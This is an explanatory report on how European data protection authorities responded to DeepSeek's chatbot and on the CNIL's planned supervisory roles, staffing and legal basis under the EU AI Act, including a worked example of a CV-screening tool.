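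In February 2025 the EDPB widened the remit of its ChatGPT task force to AI enforcement in general, and said that authorities needed a "quick response team". It wanted to coordinate national authorities' actions, particularly against AI companies with no EU establishment. DeepSeek fits that description, though the EDPB did not name it. Such a task force helps authorities share information and align their positions, but each authority still makes its own decisions.

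Berlin's commissioner took the most unusual route, reporting DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after DeepSeek did not comply with the request of 6 May. Three other German state authorities supported the move. The notices obliged Apple and Google to review the apps but not to remove them, and both companies left the apps in their German stores. Christakis and Raj worry that this use of the law makes app stores decide complicated data protection disputes, and that authorities in different countries could send them conflicting signals.

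### Acting fast or asking first

Regulators had good reasons to act fast. People were typing personal information into the chatbot every day, and a European authority cannot retrieve it from a server in China. Security researchers had also found an exposed DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, according to Lewis Silkin. A quick block had worked before, too. After the Garante blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI made changes and the service returned within weeks.

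DeepSeek reacted differently, and a year later the Italian block was still in force. The block may have protected some Italians, but it had not produced a service that met the Garante's demands. Italy's competition authority, a separate body, negotiated an agreement. It closed its case after DeepSeek promised to inform users better about possible inaccuracies, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026). DeepSeek made this promise even though it had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy.

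The best evidence for asking questions first comes from South Korea. Its regulator investigated for almost three months and learned much more than the Garante could in two days. It found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had no working age check even though its terms excluded children under 14. During the inquiry, DeepSeek added an age check, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The regulator also told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already sent.

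But besides asking questions, South Korea's regulator asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from Korean stores. DeepSeek did so, and could not gain new users through them until it had made changes. Christakis and Raj also credit the regulator's reputation for tough enforcement.

By 14 February 2025, DeepSeek had added a section for European users to its privacy policy. It set out legal bases and people's rights, and stated clearly that DeepSeek stored data in China. This was two weeks after the Italian block, but so many authorities had intervened by then that the changes can't be attributed to the block alone. Nothing published links them to the CNIL's questions.

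DeepSeek's appointment of an EU representative is easier to explain. The Greek authority issued an interim ruling on 21 May, and a week later DeepSeek said it had appointed a firm in Vienna. The Greek authority had pressed the company on one clear duty that was easy to fulfil, whereas the Berlin authority was asking it to change where its data went or leave the German app stores, which would have been a far greater burden.

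DeepSeek's December 2025 privacy policy still had important gaps. In it, DeepSeek says it trains on users' data, mainly on the basis of legitimate interest, and on personal data from public online sources. According to Christakis and Raj, DeepSeek does not clearly offer Europeans a way to opt out of training, or explain which sources it scrapes and how it filters them. Korean users have had an opt-out since March 2025.

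It was therefore reasonable for the CNIL to ask questions first, particularly as the legal argument about transfers was less simple than Berlin made it sound. But South Korea's regulator, as well as asking questions, pressed DeepSeek to change and reported its findings publicly. The CNIL has not made public what it asked DeepSeek or any deadline for an answer, so French users cannot tell whether its questions achieved anything.

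## What role does the CNIL have under the EU AI Act?

The CNIL cannot yet fine companies under the AI Act. The government wants to make it one of the Act's main enforcers, but as of early December 2026 Parliament has not passed the necessary law. For now, the CNIL deals with AI mainly through the GDPR.

### Who supervises the Act

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can supervise the system too. It would therefore be the main supervisor of a chatbot like DeepSeek's under the AI Act, while national authorities would still handle GDPR questions. The European AI Board, made up of representatives from every member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently.

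National authorities supervise most other systems. Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority, a term from product safety law. This authority checks systems on sale or in use, and can demand documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Each member state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify systems.

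The Act limits which authorities states can choose. For AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the default is the existing product regulator. For AI in financial services, it is the financial supervisor. For AI used in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires states to choose a data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence, which rules out an ordinary ministry department.

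Article 77 gives a separate role to public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system, but they cannot impose the Act's fines.

### The argument over data protection authorities

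In its report on 2024, the CNIL described these European and national levels and wrote that each state had to designate "a market surveillance authority" by 2 August 2025, though the Act allows several. The CNIL explained that the EDPB wanted data protection authorities to have this role so that national authorities would coordinate better and the Act would fit with the GDPR. The CNIL's two most senior officials predicted in the report that the Act would strongly affect the CNIL whatever France decided, because algorithms process so much personal data.

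In a statement of 16 July 2024, the EDPB asked states to choose data protection authorities for the uses in Article 74(8), and to consider them for the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, except where the Act specifies another regulator, as in finance. It argued that these authorities already have experience of how AI affects people's rights, that EU law guarantees their independence, and that appointing them would give companies and the public a single authority to contact. It also asked for more staff and money to do the work. The EDPB did not ask for data protection authorities to supervise AI in lifts or toys, so its request was narrower than the CNIL's one-sentence summary implies.

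Sectoral regulators are well suited to supervising those products. They know the manufacturers, have experience of testing, and can judge whether a machine is safe, a question that has little to do with personal data. A bank also has reason to prefer its usual supervisor to a second one. But a company selling similar software to banks, schools and hospitals may get different answers from different authorities.

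The EDPB's argument is stronger for systems that judge people, such as recruitment or policing software, because the harm often comes from how the system uses their data. France's plan broadly follows this division.

### The French scheme and the DDADUE bill

France missed the August 2025 deadline. On 9 September 2025 the economy ministry published a scheme that divides the work among existing regulators. The DGCCRF, the ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, would coordinate them and be France's single point of contact. The ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, would represent France on the AI Board, while the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical help.

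France would follow the EDPB's recommendations only in part. The CNIL would supervise many of the high-risk uses, but it would not be the contact point, a role the EDPB had also recommended for data protection authorities. It would share some tasks with the DGCCRF and with Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online platforms. The three have some experience of working together, having signed an agreement in June 2024 on enforcing the Digital Services Act. But Denis writes in the CNIL's report on 2025 that the procedures for such cooperation often still have to be set up.

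The scheme needs a law to give the authorities their powers. The government chose a DDADUE bill, an omnibus bill that adapts French law to many EU texts at once. A draft from summer 2025 already had an article on the AI Act, according to an opinion by the telecoms regulator Arcep. The Conseil d'État's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2025) records that the government sent its bill for legal review on 5 September, four days before it published the scheme.

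The bill that a Senate committee adopted on 4 February 2026 had 70 articles, on subjects from gas networks to fishing. Article 24 provided only that AI systems were subject to the AI Act, which was already true because EU regulations apply directly. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), the government still had to propose an amendment naming the authorities. The committee insisted that the full Senate be able to debate how to divide the work between the CNIL, Arcom, the DGE and the DGCCRF.

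The full Senate took up the bill on 17 February. In May, the CNIL said that Parliament was examining the national scheme and that it would give the CNIL extensive powers over education, work, elections, and policing and other core state functions.

But on 3 December 2026, actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not adopted the bill and that the government had just introduced another. The new bill's 52 articles also cover the AI Act, along with foreign investment and environmental crime. The headline calls its future uncertain, and a presidential election due in spring 2027 leaves Parliament little time.

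### Four roles, two of them still waiting

Denis describes four roles for the CNIL, which she says the executive has assigned "subject to confirmation by Parliament". Elsewhere in the report, the CNIL says it was officially designated in 2025 as an authority protecting fundamental rights. These statements are consistent because the roles have different legal sources.

| Role | Legal source | Status in early December 2026 |
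|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority, including for AI that uses personal data | GDPR and the French Data Protection Act of 1978 | In force |
| Fundamental rights authority | AI Act, Article 77 | Designated in 2025, according to the CNIL |
| Market surveillance authority for certain prohibited practices | AI Act, Articles 5 and 70 | Planned; no French law yet |
| Market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems | AI Act, Articles 70 and 74(8) | Planned; no French law yet |

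The CNIL has had the first role since long before the AI Act. For the second, a state only has to put the authority on a public list and notify the Commission, because the Act itself grants the right to see documents. The deadline for that list was 2 November 2024. The other two roles include powers to investigate and punish companies, which Parliament still has to confirm. The September 2025 announcement was therefore not a designation, and the CNIL does not yet have all four roles.

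The delay matters most for prohibited practices. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules on fines since August 2025, but the CNIL cannot yet impose those fines. It can sometimes act against the same conduct under data protection law. In 2022 it fined Clearview AI €20 million under the GDPR for building a facial recognition database from photos on the web, a practice that the AI Act now prohibits.

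The CNIL can also stop some uses of AI without relying on the Act. In May 2025 it found that Nice was illegally using an algorithm to analyse CCTV images to detect badly parked vehicles outside schools. Nice challenged the finding, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled for the CNIL in January 2026.

### New dates for high-risk systems

France has more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed them. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late. The Council and the European Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to delay the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, and the change became law as the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 (2026).

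| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, education, biometrics and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In general, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have an incentive to launch before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change.

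In *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a report for the French Senate, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) consider fixed dates the best option for companies' legal certainty, but they see the delay as a relative failure of European decision-making. They also warn against centralising supervision too much at EU level. Morin-Desailly sits on the CNIL's governing college, so she has a stake in that question.

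The Omnibus also added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which national authorities will have to enforce too. *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) lists the ban among the main points of the May agreement, together with the new timetable and the removal of some double regulation.

### Example: a tool that screens CVs

Suppose a software company in Lille sells a tool that scores job applications, and a retailer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. This tool profiles applicants, so it would not be exempt.

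Under the French scheme, the CNIL would check both companies under the AI Act from 2 December 2027. The software company is the "provider" and has most of the duties. It has to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, document how the tool works and design it so that people can oversee it. It assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier, so the CNIL's checks may be the first independent ones. The retailer is the "deployer" and has to follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, and inform its workers' representatives and the applicants.

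The CNIL already supervises the same tool under the GDPR, but under that law the retailer, as the controller, has most of the duties. The software company is normally the retailer's processor, but it becomes a controller if it keeps the CVs to train its own model.

| Question | AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR, now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training data acceptable? | It must be relevant, sufficiently representative and checked for bias | Its use needs a legal basis and must be limited to what is necessary |
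| What must a person do? | Oversee the tool and be able to override it | Take a real part in decisions with serious effects, with limited exceptions |
| What do applicants learn? | That the retailer uses a high-risk system to help decide about them | How it uses their data and, for automated decisions, the logic involved |
| What must the companies document? | Technical design, risk management and logs | Mainly an impact assessment |
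| What is the highest fine? | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

The GDPR and the AI Act overlap most on human involvement. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. A recruiter who interviews only the top 20 candidates on an AI tool's list may therefore breach the GDPR, even if the tool has an override button that satisfies the AI Act. In 2024 the CNIL advised three public AI projects, including one by the employment agency France Travail, and its work covered what counts as meaningful human intervention.

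The two laws differ on the use of sensitive data to address bias. To check whether the tool rejects applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the software company may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally prohibits it from using. The AI Act allows this under conditions, to detect and correct bias, and the Omnibus loosens those conditions. Morin-Desailly and Daniel call the wider use of sensitive data dangerous, although a company will find it hard to correct discrimination that it cannot measure.

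Having one authority apply both laws would help, because it could examine the documentation and the impact assessment together and give the companies one answer. It could also fine a company under both laws, though the AI Act requires authorities to take into account any fine already imposed for the same conduct under another law. A rejected applicant could also complain of discrimination to the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, or go to court.

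The procedures also differ because the AI Act has no lead authority. The CNIL could check the tool on the French market even if the software company had its European headquarters in Dublin.

A version of the tool that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews would very probably already be illegal under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

### Does the CNIL have enough staff?

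Thomas Dautieu, the CNIL's head of legal support, expects the CNIL to regulate most high-risk systems, according to its report on 2025. The Act lists eight high-risk areas, and the CNIL would supervise at least part of six: biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, and the combined area of justice and democratic processes.

The CNIL's resources have grown much more slowly than its tasks. It had 298 posts and a budget of €28.2 million in 2024, and 303 posts and €30.2 million in 2025. The extra money went on salaries, while the budget for operations and investment fell slightly. The CNIL had planned for ten new posts in 2025 and got six. It assigned three to complaints and inspections, the others to work such as public information, accessibility and an anti-scam filter, and none to the AI department. It got no new posts in 2026.

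The CNIL's AI department has six people, about 2% of its staff. The CNIL has more AI expertise than this suggests, because the department belongs to a technology directorate of about 33 people (11% of the staff), and lawyers and inspectors elsewhere also work on AI. But all of them have other work too. In 2025, the CNIL received 20,150 complaints and 6,167 data breach notifications.

Market surveillance is also a new kind of work for the CNIL. Under the GDPR it mostly examines how an organisation uses data, whereas under the AI Act it would have to judge whether a product is accurate, robust and well documented. It would have to assess some biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities before anyone could use them. Denis says adapting to this work is one of the CNIL's two main short-term challenges, along with learning to apply the Act in practice.

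The CNIL has started to prepare for the AI Act. In 2025 it set up an internal working group that learns from existing market surveillance authorities, and it is developing the PANAME tests with other public bodies, which spreads the cost. It has little money to do more alone, because fixed costs take up over 87% of its operating budget and leave only about €500,000 a year for new projects.

Denis also wants companies' data protection officers to play a leading role in complying with the Act. In a 2025 survey, 60% of them said they were often involved in AI projects, but they reported a strong need for support and training.

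The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate staff, money and technical resources, and six specialists are too few to oversee most of the systems on the high-risk list. They can write guidance and follow up serious complaints, but they could not regularly test recruitment, school and police systems across the country. The postponement to December 2027 gives the government another year to fund the work and gives the CNIL time to recruit and train staff.
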